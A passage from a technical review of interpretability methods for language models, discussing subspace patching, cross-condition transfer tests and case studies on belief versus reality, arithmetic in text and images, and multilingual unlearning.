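Transfer can be very weak even when cosines are similar. In the earlier example with perpendicular colour changes, the two learned directions had a cosine of 0.57, but to first order, patching one of them in the other condition would have only 15% of the effect it has in its own condition.

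Sharma and colleagues compared the overlap between subspaces for different kinds of refusal with the effects of removing those subspaces in six language models. They removed the rank-two subspace for one kind, such as refusing copyright requests, and measured how the margin between refusing and complying changed for other kinds. High overlap made an effect more likely, but some pairs with high overlap affected each other weakly and some with low overlap affected each other strongly. The effect of one kind on another also differed from the effect in reverse, which overlap cannot predict because it is symmetric. Most pairs overlapped heavily at first, but the overlaps varied widely after the researchers removed the two directions that correlated best with the decision to refuse. The raw values had therefore mostly reflected an output stage that all kinds of refusal share.

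### Decoders that generalise across conditions

Neuroscientists usually test for a shared format with decoders. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, review studies that train a classifier on brain activity in one context and test it in another. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, use this method to define an abstract format. A variable has an abstract format if a linear decoder trained under some conditions can read it under conditions absent from training. They call the decoder's accuracy under those new conditions cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP).

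Their monkeys saw one of four images and had to release or hold a button. The correct action and the reward for each image changed without warning between two contexts, which gave eight types of trial. To measure CCGP for context, the researchers could train a decoder to tell the contexts apart on rewarded trials and test it on unrewarded ones. An ordinary decoder trains on some trials of every type, so its test trials differ from its training trials only by noise.

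The two scores can differ greatly. Shortly after an image appeared, an ordinary decoder read the context from neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, while CCGP was at chance. The neurons held the information, but not in a form that carried over between trial types. In the anterior cingulate cortex just before the image appeared, the ordinary decoder's accuracy was again about 0.9, and CCGP was about 0.8.

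Bernardi and colleagues also computed a parallelism score, which measures whether the vector separating two values of a variable points the same way in different conditions. If the interaction term g(c, k) is zero, the vector from blue to red is identical in belief and reality, so the cosine between the two vectors is 1. In the quarter-turn example, the vectors are perpendicular, so the cosine is 0.

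It is less certain whether the animals used the abstract format. On error trials, cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) for context was significantly lower in all three brain areas, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not fall significantly in any of them. But in the prefrontal area the two drops were almost equal, at 0.069 (standard deviation 0.030) for CCGP and 0.063 (standard deviation 0.090) for ordinary decoding. The data therefore link errors to a loss of CCGP but do not show that ordinary decoding was unaffected.

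Bernardi and colleagues trained a network to report whether a handwritten digit was odd and whether it was above four. A linear decoder could read any division of the eight digits into two equal groups from the last hidden layer, but only the two reported properties had a CCGP above chance, so the required outputs had shaped that layer's format.

CCGP is a stricter test related to probe transfer, and it shows that one readout could serve both conditions. *Testing the generalization of neural representations* argues that the brain plausibly has such a readout when the decoder works on the spikes of individual neurons. In an artificial network, this argument is unnecessary because a patch tests the network's own readout. Decoder studies also don't always report the two directions of transfer separately. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, for instance, trains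 and tests in both directions and averages the scores, which would hide a format that transfers only one way.

### Two subspaces and two readouts

If the colour subspace transfers between belief and reality, this supports the claim that they share a format, but not that they differ by a tag. The tag needs its own test, and intervening on either subspace should leave the other's readout unchanged. The full design therefore intervenes on each subspace and measures both readouts each time.

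Each text mentions one colour. The content subspace comes from belief texts alone, and the condition subspace from texts with only some of the colours, so that both can be tested on cases not used to find them. The content readout is the logit difference between two colours. The condition readout is the logit difference between "yes" and "no" when the model is asked whether the colour is only what Anna thinks. Donors differ from receivers in both colour and condition. If they differed in only one, a patch could not transfer a difference in the other, and some predictions of no change would be true by construction. Ablation replaces the component in the content subspace with its average over colours, and the component in the condition subspace with the midpoint between the two conditions.

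If the network has shared content plus a tag that it uses, the results should be as follows.

| Intervention | Content readout | Condition readout |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the content subspace | Donor's colour, in both conditions | No change |
| Ablate the content subspace | No preference between colours, in both conditions | No change |
| Patch the condition subspace | No change | Donor's condition, for every colour |
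| Ablate the condition subspace | No change | No preference between conditions, for every colour |

Each way of failing supports a different reading.

| Result that contradicts the prediction | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Patching the content subspace changes the colour in belief runs only | Two formats |
| Patching the content subspace also changes the condition | The subspace contains part of the tag |
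| Ablating the content subspace removes the colour in belief runs only | Separate stores of colour, or a second copy in reality runs |
| Ablating the content subspace disturbs the condition readout | General damage, or a subspace that is too broad |
| Patching the condition subspace produces the donor's colour | Output preparation |
| Patching the condition subspace erases the colour | Edge of two formats |
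| Patching the condition subspace leaves the condition readout unchanged | Leftover of wording |
| Ablating the condition subspace leaves the condition readout unchanged | Leftover of wording, or a second copy of the tag |
| Ablating the condition subspace removes the colour in one condition | Edge of two formats |

Repeating the condition patch with texts in which Anna is wrong would test for a switch. A switch is compatible with a shared format, since the same mechanism can read both stored colours. When the colour survives ablation, the ablation rows are weaker evidence than the patching rows, because a backup can preserve the colour. A finding of "no change" also needs a margin set in advance and a random control, since a small sample can hide a real effect.

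Steele and colleagues used patching to fill in a grid of this kind in their study of different contexts. They gave the model a rule that sent blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour the model reported and another to change the recipient it inferred.

| Model and subspace | Reported colour changed | Inferred recipient changed |
|---|---|---|
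| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on recipient | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Falcon3-3B, trained on colour | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Falcon3-3B, trained on recipient | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Steele and colleagues conclude that the value a model reports is separable from the value it reasons with. In Qwen, the colour subspace changed none of the recipients. This could also mean that the subspace only prepares the colour word for output, in which case it would change the report alone. The recipient depends on the colour, so a subspace that held the colour for general use should have changed both answers. The study's site in Qwen was layer 34 of 36, where the model is likely to be preparing its output. In Falcon3 the site was layer 13 of 22, and the colour subspace changed nearly half of the recipients. A grid with just the diagonal cells would have shown only two perfect successes in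 each model.

### Four kinds of evidence and a stress test

A component can pass several standard tests without carrying anything that works in another context. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) showed this for attention heads in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The table shows Qwen's results on time arithmetic, in which the model has to give the time a certain number of hours before or after a given time.

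| Kind of evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the five selected heads to zero | The correct answer's log-probability fell by 1.875, against at most 0.486 on other tasks |
| Decodability | Read the type of task from the selected heads | Accuracy of 0.77 to 0.91 across Qwen's tasks |
| Same-prompt repair | Restore the leading head's own output at the prompt | 0.82 of the damage repaired |
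| Cross-prompt transfer | Copy that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt | The source answer's log-probability rose by 1.209 |

A fall of 1.875 in log-probability makes the correct answer about 6.5 times less likely. The patch carried over the donor prompt in general, with no sign of an effect specific to addition, although by the usual standards this fall and the rise of 1.209 make the head a good candidate for where the model stores the requested operation. When Quirke copied the head's output from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the receiver, the log-probability of the source answer still rose, by 1.338. It also rose for implausible answers and for answers that differed only in format. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the head is in the model's first layer, where its input is still close to the raw tokens.

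Quirke uses three more controls to rule out other explanations. The first uses a donor with the same answer but a different operation, to test whether the patch merely promotes an answer word. The second copies a prompt's own activations back into it, which should change nothing. The third makes a random edit of equal size. Quirke also requires the top-ranked answer to change. Strengthening one subspace of a Qwen head steadily shifted log-probabilities, by up to 0.222, but changed none of the answers in a set of ten cases where the top answers were close.

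Eight of the heads or groups of heads that Quirke reports in detail passed the first three tests with a repair of at least 0.7 at the prompt, but all eight failed the fourth. Five had effects close to zero or in the wrong direction, and three had broad effects like the one in time arithmetic. Necessity, decodability and repair therefore do not guarantee transfer, at least for these heads. Repair can succeed without transfer because it puts back exactly what the experimenter removed, which restores every kind of information at once, including any that is useful only in that prompt.

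It is harder to say what the failures show about the model. A test that never succeeds might be insensitive, so Quirke ran two positive controls:

- In Qwen, adding a known function vector, a direction that represents a task, to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised success on comparisons from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the same vector had no effect.
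- Quirke trained a two-layer transformer on addition and subtraction modulo 10 with three random seeds. In one seed, a compact state carried the operation, and adding the corresponding direction changed the operation in 0.94 of cases, against 0.33 for the best random control. The other two seeds formed no such state, so they could not test the method.

Neither control matches the main experiment, in which a single head's output must override an explicit instruction that other heads can still read. The function vector failed under those conditions even though it represents the task, so a failed transfer cannot show that a head carries no operation. Only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task received the full set of controls, each task had 25 prompts, and the head experiments lack complete confidence intervals. For prompts that combine two operations, Quirke tested a direction in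 Qwen's residual stream instead of single heads. That direction produced the source operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way. The 95% upper bound of 0.109 on the success rate excludes a large effect for that direction and layer, but not for others.

Cross-condition transfer has a partial safeguard against this ambiguity because its denominator is a positive control. If a subspace reliably changes belief answers in belief runs, the site and method can override the receiver's text. If that subspace then fails in reality runs, where reality's own subspace succeeds, insensitivity is an unlikely explanation. Quirke's same-computation control also applies. In the cup example, the equivalent control for the condition subspace uses a donor from a differently worded story in the same condition as the receiver. If that donor changes the condition readout as much as a donor from the other condition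 does, the patch is transferring the story's wording.

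## Three cases: belief and reality, arithmetic, and languages

Several 2026 studies applied these tests to trained language models in three settings: a colour that is either believed or real, a number computed from text or from an image, and the same facts or maths problems in several languages. The conditions within each setting share a good deal, but the way they share it differs between settings.

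### The same colour directions for belief and reality

In the belief study by Steele and colleagues, each text gives one object two colours, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The two sentences come in random order, so a model can't succeed by always repeating the last colour. The model then has to complete "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is", or "The cup is". The last ending doesn't specify belief or reality, and the models mostly complete it with the real colour. The main tests used base versions of Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, which aren't trained to follow instructions. Such models tend to repeat the most recent colour unless they are given examples, so each prompt began with a few worked examples in different wording. The three models then gave the right colour at least 90% of the time.

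Steele and colleagues used DAS to find a subspace at the colour word that controls the answer about Anna's belief. They then patched the same subspace while asking about the real cup, and repeated the test in the other direction. Transfer, measured as a share of each subspace's effect in its own condition, averaged 0.95 in Qwen, 0.89 in Mistral and 0.87 in OLMo-2, compared with about 0.03 for random subspaces. Their summary range of 89% to 95% leaves out the OLMo-2 average. Transfer was also high at five depths of a smaller Qwen model, and it reached 0.94 in the 14B model when materials replaced colours. They call this subspace a value slot because it controls the colour in the answer whether the question is about Anna's belief or the real cup.

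However, the texts make high transfer fairly likely. The word "blue" is the same in a sentence about Anna's belief as in one about the real cup, and the residual stream keeps traces of each word's initial vector. A subspace that only identified colour words would therefore transfer between almost any two sentences.

Beliefs that the model has to infer are a somewhat harder test. In these texts, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. Changing whom Carol sees changed the answer about her belief in 99% of cases in the 7B Qwen model, while adding a sentence about who saw what never changed a belief stated in the text. The two kinds of belief therefore depend on different computations, even though, as described earlier, their subspaces largely transfer to each other in base models. The colour word still appears in these texts. Describing the colour indirectly,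 for example as that of a ripe tomato, would show whether the slot holds more than the identity of a word.

The state at the colour word also carries the condition. A probe there distinguished belief from reality with an accuracy of 1.000 in every layer from 1 to 28 of the instruction-tuned 7B Qwen model. An experimenter who studied only the colour word could wrongly conclude from patching the value slot that the model hardly separates belief from reality, since the same subspace moves both answers. They could also wrongly conclude from the probe that a tag at the colour word produces the separation, although no patch there has shown that the tag affects any answer. Steele and colleagues found a subspace at the last word of the question that does control the choice.

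### A switch at the end of the question

Steele and colleagues used donors with different colours to distinguish a switch from output preparation. For example, the receiver might be the text about Anna's cup, ending in "The cup is", and the donor a text in which Ben believes a bowl is green. A switch should change the answer from "red" to "blue", while output preparation should change it to "green".

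The patched models gave the equivalent of "blue" in all 90 test texts for each model and never gave the donor's colour. Donors about reality likewise changed answers about Anna's belief to the cup's real colour. Counting only the top answer could hide a smaller shift towards the donor's colour, so Steele and colleagues also checked the probabilities. The probability of the donor's colour stayed below 0.08.

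They call these subspaces routers and trained one for each direction of the switch. If belief and reality were two settings of a single switch, either router should work in both directions. In the main runs, a router used in the wrong direction had at most 0.16 of the right router's effect, and in Mistral it had no effect. This is below the limit of 0.30 that Steele and colleagues had set before they tested Mistral and OLMo-2. The closest directions in the two routers had cosines of only 0.19 to 0.28. Some of this separation may come from the training texts, because the two routers had different kinds of donor and started from different questions. The belief router does not depend on a single verb, since in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, a router trained with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced".

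The next test removed a router from runs that had received no patch. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model and question | Before | After removing the matching router |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, belief | 0.956 | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B, reality | 1.000 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, belief | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reality | 0.77 | 0.02 |

Removing the relevant router moved the models towards the other colour in the text. The colours themselves therefore survived, as they should if the ablation affects a switch. Removing the other router, or a random subspace of rank eight, had very little effect.

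If the ablation simply disabled the switch, the models should give their default answer, the real colour, to both questions. That would explain the errors about belief but not the errors about reality. Perhaps the two routers compete, and removing one lets the other determine the answer. Or the ablation, which set the coordinates to zero, may have given them an extreme value for these states, as in the earlier example where zero pushed every run far to one side. Replacing the coordinates with the midpoint between the two conditions would help to decide between these explanations.

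Steele and colleagues take the ablation as evidence that the routers lie on the network's ordinary pathway. The ablation shows that the answers are very sensitive to these subspaces in ordinary runs, but it does not rule out a dormant direction, because ablation can activate a dormant unit just as patching can. In Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, an input of 5 gives the state (5, 0, 5). Zero ablation along the disputed direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes this to (2.5, −2.5, 5). The output falls from 5 to 2 × (−2.5) + 5 = 0, even though unit 3 still has the value 5. Tracing which attention heads write to the routers and which read from them would be better evidence, but Steele and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested how attention uses the routers.

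That test also matters for the claim in the study's title that the separation lives in routing. To answer the question about Anna, the network has to attend to her colour rather than the other one, so something has to distinguish the two colour words. The tag that the probe reads is an obvious candidate, although the network might use the neighbouring words instead. An experimenter could swap the two words' tags and leave the colours in place. If the answer about Anna changed to "red", the separation would depend on the colour words as well as on the end of the question.

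The study has other limits, most of which Steele and colleagues state themselves:

- All the texts are short templates.
- The 7B Qwen models answered unpatched questions accurately enough in only one of five samples of texts, though transfer stayed between 0.81 and 0.92. The 14B model passed in all five.
- Patching a belief donor into a question that is already about belief should change nothing. In Qwen it partly disrupted the answer. In Mistral this control was uninformative, since the score of 0.667 was close to the random baseline of 0.633.

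Steele and colleagues attribute the disruption to slightly unusual donor states. In Qwen, then, the patch probably transfers something besides the choice of condition.

### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

In the companion study, Steele and colleagues tested whether one router also works in other contexts where an object can have a different colour, such as a painting, yesterday or a hypothetical. They trained a router on one kind of context and tested it on the others. Transfer was 0.885 in Pythia-2.8b, 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.711 in Falcon3-3B. Routers trained on paintings transferred less well than the others in all three models.

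This is compatible with separate routers for belief and reality, because each text in these tests had only two colours, one real and one not. A router that selected whichever colour is not real would work for beliefs, paintings and hypotheticals. Steele and colleagues say that the router is shared among non-actual contexts, and that they don't yet know whether two of these contexts have separate routers when they compete.

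Their experiments with combined contexts suggest that they can. Some texts contrasted what Alice believes now with what she used to believe. The value slot for past beliefs transferred to present ones at 0.90, but neither router affected the other kind of belief. Paintings of photographs, photographs of paintings and paintings within beliefs gave much the same pattern.

The companion study also shows how much the result depends on training the directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, patching along the difference between the two conditions' means changed 58.3% of answers, the same as patching along a random direction. Patching along one learned direction changed 88.3%, and using four changed all of them. When a learned subspace does so much better than the difference in means, it needs to be compared with whole-state patching, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend.

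The word "slot" may also suggest a more permanent store than the evidence supports. In a summary of the work, Steele and colleagues say that the model reads the value again from the text at each question. In texts with two objects, a probe at the mention of one object could read the other object's colours almost as well as that object's own, and the small difference disappeared after about sixteen filler sentences.

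### Sums in text and images

Juan and colleagues gave the multimodal model Gemma4-12B-it additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99, either as text or as a picture of the same expression. In each of the four conditions (addition or subtraction, text or picture), they used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace at layer 43 of 48, at the last position before the answer. Patching a condition's own subspace made the model write the donor's complete answer in 69% to 86% of cases. They report transfer between conditions as a share of the effect of patching the destination condition's own subspace.

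A subspace found on addition worked well on subtraction and vice versa, with an average transfer of 77.3% when both operations were presented as text or both as images. When a subspace was reused directly between text and images, transfer averaged 45.5% (57.7% from images to text and 33.4% from text to images). The directions used for text and images are therefore partly different.

Juan and colleagues then tested whether the numbers have the same arrangement in both formats. Changing an answer from 31 to 52 moves the state by some vector. Let Δz be the 22 coordinates of that movement inside a condition's subspace. Using many such changes, they fitted

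Δz(image) ≈ αQ Δz(text)

where Q is one rotation for all numbers (reflections are also allowed) and α is one scale factor. For new expressions, they took the movement from a text run, applied αQ, and added the result to an image run. They did the same from images to text. This recovered 91.4% of the effect.

The 45.5% and 91.4% figures cover different sets of conditions. The 91.4% figure and the table cover only the four pairs with the same operation, where direct reuse recovers 53.2%. When the operation also changes, the fitted map recovers 80.7%, and the published averages imply that direct reuse recovers about 38%.

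| What the experimenters transferred | Effect recovered |
|---|---|
| The subspace itself, with no map | 53.2% |
| Movements with the fitted scale only | 0.6% |
| Movements with a random rotation and the fitted scale | under 1% |
| Movements with the fitted rotation | 71.8% |
| Movements with the fitted rotation and scale | 91.4% |
| Movements with any linear map | 96.3% |

### How much the rotation allows

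A rotation in 22 dimensions has 22 × 21/2 = 231 adjustable numbers, and the scale adds one more. But a scaled rotation preserves every angle and every ratio of distances, so it can match two arrangements only if they already have the same shape. No rotation could repair the earlier example in which red and green had swapped corners of a square. An unrestricted linear map has 484 adjustable numbers and can also stretch and shear the arrangement, yet it recovered only five percentage points more, so most of the match comes from the arrangement's shape.

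The evidence that text and images use different directions comes from direct reuse, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes within a subspace. The near-zero scores in the table are weaker evidence because DAS does not determine those axes. Two searches could return the same subspace with different axes, and scaling alone would then fail because translating between them requires a rotation.

Direct reuse and the fitted map also measure different things. To test direct reuse from text to images, the experimenters edited the text condition's directions in an image run, using new values from another image run. The resulting 53.2% measures how well one format's directions control the other. With the fitted map, they edited the image condition's own directions using new values from text, so the 91.4% measures how well one format's movements predict the other's. Adding the text movement to the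 image state without a map would test directly whether the two formats use the same vectors.

Juan and colleagues conclude from the scale factors that numbers lie closer together in image runs, at about 0.65 of their distance in text runs. For addition, α was 0.639 from text to images and 1.283 from images to text. The product of the two would be 1 if the match were exact, but it is 0.82 because a least-squares fit shrinks imperfect predictions in both directions. Over the whole fit, this product equals the squared cosine between predicted and actual movements, and the reported cosine of 0.902 gives 0.81. Taking the square root of the ratio of the two factors removes the shrinkage and gives √(0.639/1.283) = 0.71, so numbers are closer together in image runs, but by somewhat less than Juan and colleagues conclude. The predicted movements also miss the true direction by roughly 25 degrees.

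A stricter test fitted the map on 80 of the 100 answers and held out the other 20. It used the 13 directions of each subspace that the output layer cannot use to choose between digits. The nearest match among the 20 held-out numbers was correct in 75.5% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing. Shuffling the numbers' labels lowered the score to 5.2%, so the freedom to choose a rotation cannot by itself produce such a match. But random 13-dimensional subspaces outside the digit readout scored 38.3%, so much of the shared shape extends beyond the learned directions. This was even clearer in Ministral-3-14B, where the learned directions scored 93.4% and random ones 72.3%.

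The four conditions are also consistent with being rotated and scaled copies of one common arrangement. In 13 dimensions, a map made of a rotation and a scale has 79 parameters, so separate maps in each direction between every pair of conditions need twelve maps and 948 parameters. If the conditions share an arrangement, maps from three of them to the fourth are enough, with 237 parameters. The three maps matched the new numbers just as well as the twelve, at 74.8% compared with 73.4%.

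Gemma writes a two-digit answer one digit at a time. When Juan and colleagues took the nine digit-choosing directions from a run with the answer 52 and the other 13 directions from a run with the answer 57, the model usually wrote 57. Over all such pairs, it gave the answer from the 13 directions in 69.2% of cases, compared with 8.9% when those directions came from an unrelated number. They interpret the 13 directions as an abstract number that the model writes out over time. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that these directions prepare the output one digit further ahead. They swapped directions only within each condition, so the evidence that these directions match between text and images is purely geometric.

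By the definition used so far, a format that needs a rotation is not shared. A fixed readout that worked on text states would misread numbers from images, just as it misread the colours after a quarter turn. The result is better described as the same geometry in different coordinates. Text and images could still count as sharing a format at a later stage if the network itself applied the rotation before reading the number. Text and image runs end in the same digit logits, so the remaining layers must bring them together. They could do this through the directions that the formats already share, or by processing text and images differently. Juan and colleagues computed the rotation themselves, and their results don't show that any component of Gemma performs it.

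### Facts in several languages

For languages, the closest counterpart to these tests edits the model's weights. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tried to make models forget invented facts about fictional authors. They translated questions about these facts into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters. Their method compares how the weights change when a model learns these facts and when it learns unrelated tasks, to estimate which directions in the weights encode the facts in a given language. It then projects those directions out of the weights.

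They split the directions for each language into a core that all the languages share and a remainder at right angles to it. Removing the core made the model forget the facts in every language but left most of its general ability intact. Removing one language's remainder made the model forget the facts in that language alone and modestly reduced its general ability.

A fact in Hindi therefore seems to need both the core and the Hindi remainder, much as the answer in the earlier case required both carriers. The result does not show what each part contributes. The core might hold the fact while the remainder connects it to Hindi questions, or both might hold parts of the fact. Lizzo and Heck did not copy the core into a model without the facts, so they have evidence only of necessity, not sufficiency. They present the two ablations only as a plot, and the score behind it is a p-value. They count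 values above 0.1 as successful forgetting, but failing to find a statistical difference is weaker evidence than showing that a fact is gone.

Ordinary unlearning in one language shows in more detail what the languages share. The table shows scores for the multilingual model Aya-23 after it unlearned the facts in English.

| Language of the test | Forgetting score |
|---|---|
| English | 0.315 |
| Italian | 0.263 |
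| Spanish | 0.248 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.149 |
| Hindi in its own script | 0.040 |
| Chinese in Latin letters | 0.153 |
| Chinese in its own script | 0.046 |

Forgetting transferred to Hindi and Chinese only when they were written in Latin letters, although the facts were the same in either script. Some of what languages share in the weights may therefore depend on similar spelling and tokens as well as on meaning. Transfer was also asymmetric, which is another reason to test both directions. Unlearning in Hindi script gave a score of only 0.008 in English.

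None of this directly supports a claim about activations. Removing directions from one component's output weights has the same effect as ablating its activations, as in Khemais's experiments. But Lizzo and Heck's directions describe how the weights changed during training. Removing them alters the model for every input, whereas a patch can replace the content of a single text.

### Removing language from activations

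Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, edited activations instead. They started from a proposal that weakening the language-specific part of language models' middle layers would improve their reasoning in other languages. They used 7,500 maths problems in eleven languages to estimate the subspace in which the languages' average states differ. In a second method, they compared translations of each problem. They tested both methods on 250 other problems, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

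If v is the difference between a problem's states in two languages, the subspace captures the share

‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

of it. Around the middle of the network, where this share was lowest, ten directions captured between 24.0% and 46.2%, depending on the model and the method. More than half of the change from one language to another therefore lay outside the subspace. Directions chosen only for their high variance, without any language labels, did about as well, so a large share does not show that a subspace is specific to language.

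Punglia and colleagues then deleted the mean-based subspace and repeated the check that Jiang recommends. In three of the four models, the accuracy of a probe trained before the deletion fell from 100% to between 24.3% and 35.7%. A probe trained afterwards still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

This is compatible with the theorem in *LEACE* that linear probes fail once every class has the same mean. Eleven language means differ in at most ten directions, so deleting all ten makes the means equal, but only on the problems used to find the subspace. The probes read states from a different set of problems, where the language means evidently differ in further directions. Erasure can therefore be complete on one set of texts and leave the variable fully readable on another, which is a good reason to refit probes on the texts the experiment will use.

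The effect on answers was also mixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edits weakened the language component in the middle layers and strengthened it in the last eight. The table shows percentages of responses.

| Edit | Correct answer | In the problem's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Ten directions, half dose | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| One direction, full dose | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

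The first two columns correspond to a content readout and a condition readout. The ten-direction edit gave the highest accuracy of the 37 versions that Punglia and colleagues tried, but it also made the model answer many problems in the wrong language. The edit would look like an improvement in reasoning if accuracy were the only measure. The one-direction edit raised the share of responses that were both correct and in the right language by 1.60 points, but the researchers selected it on the same problems they used to score it.

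The gains may not come from removing interference between language and reasoning. Punglia and colleagues changed only the language of the worked examples and the answer cue, without editing the activations or translating the problem. On nine languages, Chinese examples raised Qwen's accuracy by 3.42 points and lowered its use of the problem's language by 95.45 points. Response length may also have contributed to the gains in the intervention runs. Responses could have at most 512 tokens, and without any intervention 78.8% of those in Telugu reached this limit. A model that switches to English needs fewer tokens and is more likely to finish.

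At full dose, the one-direction edit weakened the language component by only 30% in the middle layers, so these runs do not test what happens when that component is removed. They show that a partial change to the condition can leave most of the content usable, as one would expect if the languages share much of their mathematical reasoning. Punglia and colleagues did not copy a problem's content from one language into another, so the runs do not show that the languages represent a problem in the same coordinates.

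Some languages may also be less separate from each other than others. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 28 pairs of languages in three models, using the vectors that produce each word's logit. After adjusting for correlations among these vectors, directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular. The remaining overlap was larger for related languages. Adding these directions to a state shifted the logits but gave little control over the text the models wrote. If activations inside the network have a similar structure, removing what is specific to Spanish could affect Portuguese more than German.

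### Comparing the three outcomes

| Case | What the conditions share | What differs | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief and reality | Directions for the colour | A switch at the end of the question | Whether the tag at the colour word guides the switch |
| Text and images | The arrangement of the numbers | The coordinates and the scale | Whether a component of the network applies the rotation |
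| Languages | A core in the weights | Remainders that each language also needs | Whether content can move between languages |

How well a subspace found in one condition works in another differs across the three cases. Between belief and reality, the colour subspace works almost as well without any change. Between text and images, the number subspace loses about half its effect, and transferring a number accurately requires a fitted map. For facts in several languages, removing the core affects all the languages, but leaving it intact does not guarantee that the model can still use a fact in every one.

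The experiments differ in more than their conditions, so their outcomes cannot be used to rank the three cases by how much the conditions share. Steele and colleagues' texts contain the same colour words in both conditions, which favours shared coordinates, whereas an arithmetic expression in an image shares no tokens with its text version. Juan and colleagues also worked at the last position before the answer, because earlier positions in a text have no counterpart in an image. A study of belief and reality limited to that position would have found the switch and missed the value slot. The arithmetic study could likewise have missed a common code elsewhere in the network.

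None of the language studies copied content from a run in one language into a run in another, so they cannot distinguish shared coordinates from a shared geometry. Such a test looks feasible, since Punglia and colleagues cite earlier patching experiments in which concepts were partly separable from the output language. One could copy the state for a fact from a French run into an English one, first unchanged and then after a rotation fitted on other facts. Languages would resemble belief and reality if the unchanged copy produced the right English answer, and text and images if only the rotated copy did.

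## What a passed test says about the content of a subspace

When a subspace passes both tests, the experimenter still has to say what it represents. Experimenters usually name the subspace after what they varied in the texts, such as belief and reality or correct and incorrect sums, because the subspace follows that variation. But a second variable may have varied along with the first. The search may also have been flexible enough to find a subspace to fit any name, or the method may give equally good results on a network that never learned the task.

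### A correlated variable

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, a 2026 ICML paper, used DAS to look for a subspace for "arithmetic truth" in three instruction-tuned language models. The models judged whether a piece of arithmetic was correct, and patching the subspace could steer wrong verdicts towards right ones. On held-out items, a probe trained to predict whether the arithmetic was correct did no better than chance, while a probe trained to predict the model's verdict was right every time. The paper concludes that the subspace encodes a bias in the model's prediction.

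Patching a subspace can correct a model's mistakes even if the subspace does not encode the truth, because a verdict has only two values and changing a wrong one always makes it right. The experimenter who picks the donors supplies the knowledge of which verdicts to change and in which direction.

Ordinary test items make it hard to tell whether a subspace encodes the truth about a sum or only the model's verdict on it. Suppose half the sums are correct, the model judges 90% of them rightly, and its errors are spread evenly over correct and incorrect sums. If a subspace encodes only the verdict, a probe for truth still scores 90%, and the subspace carries about 0.53 bits of information about the truth, out of a possible 1. These figures fall to chance, 50% and 0 bits, only when the model is wrong as often as it is right. The experimenter therefore needs equal numbers of four kinds of item: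 correct sums judged rightly, correct sums judged wrongly, incorrect sums judged rightly, and incorrect sums judged wrongly.

The same items make better donors. Take a receiver with an incorrect sum that the model judges incorrect.

| Donor | Result if the subspace holds the truth | Result if it holds the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sum, judged incorrect | Verdict moves towards "correct" | No change |
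| Incorrect sum, judged correct | No change | Verdict moves towards "correct" |

Even a clean result in the last column doesn't show whether the subspace encodes an output bias or the model's estimate of the truth. A model that miscalculates has a wrong estimate of whether the sum is correct, and that estimate will agree with its verdict. An output bias would produce a perfect score for the verdict and a chance score for the truth, but so would an internal estimate of truth that is wrong half the time. To separate the estimate from the answer, the experimenter can change how one maps onto the other, for example by asking for a fruit if the sum is correct and an animal if it isn't, and then reversing the rule. A subspace for estimated truth should keep its coding when the answer words are swapped.

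One of the paper's findings supports its interpretation. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models' answers improved because the computation bypassed the subspace, whereas a general estimate of truth would probably have stayed in use. The perfect probe score is weaker evidence, because if a model gives nearly the same verdict on every item, a constant guess would score almost as well.

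Truth is particularly hard to separate from its correlates. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that experimenters can label only sentences whose truth is settled, and most such sentences are also easy to verify online and widely believed. They had earlier re-examined probes that identified true sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France", with high accuracy. The original datasets contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

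Deliberately varying the correlation between concepts is a more systematic check. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) introduces a dataset that lets experimenters adjust this correlation. Sparse autoencoders and sparse probes separated the concepts well by correlational measures, but this did not predict whether steering one concept would leave the others unchanged. Concepts in subspaces that don't overlap can still be impossible to change independently, so experimenters have to test the separation with interventions as well as probes.

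In the cup example, adding a third colour would help show whether a subspace selects Anna's belief or just a colour that the cup isn't. If Anna thinks the cup is blue, its label says green and it is actually red, a subspace that selects her belief should give "blue". A subspace that selects any colour the cup isn't could just as well give "green".

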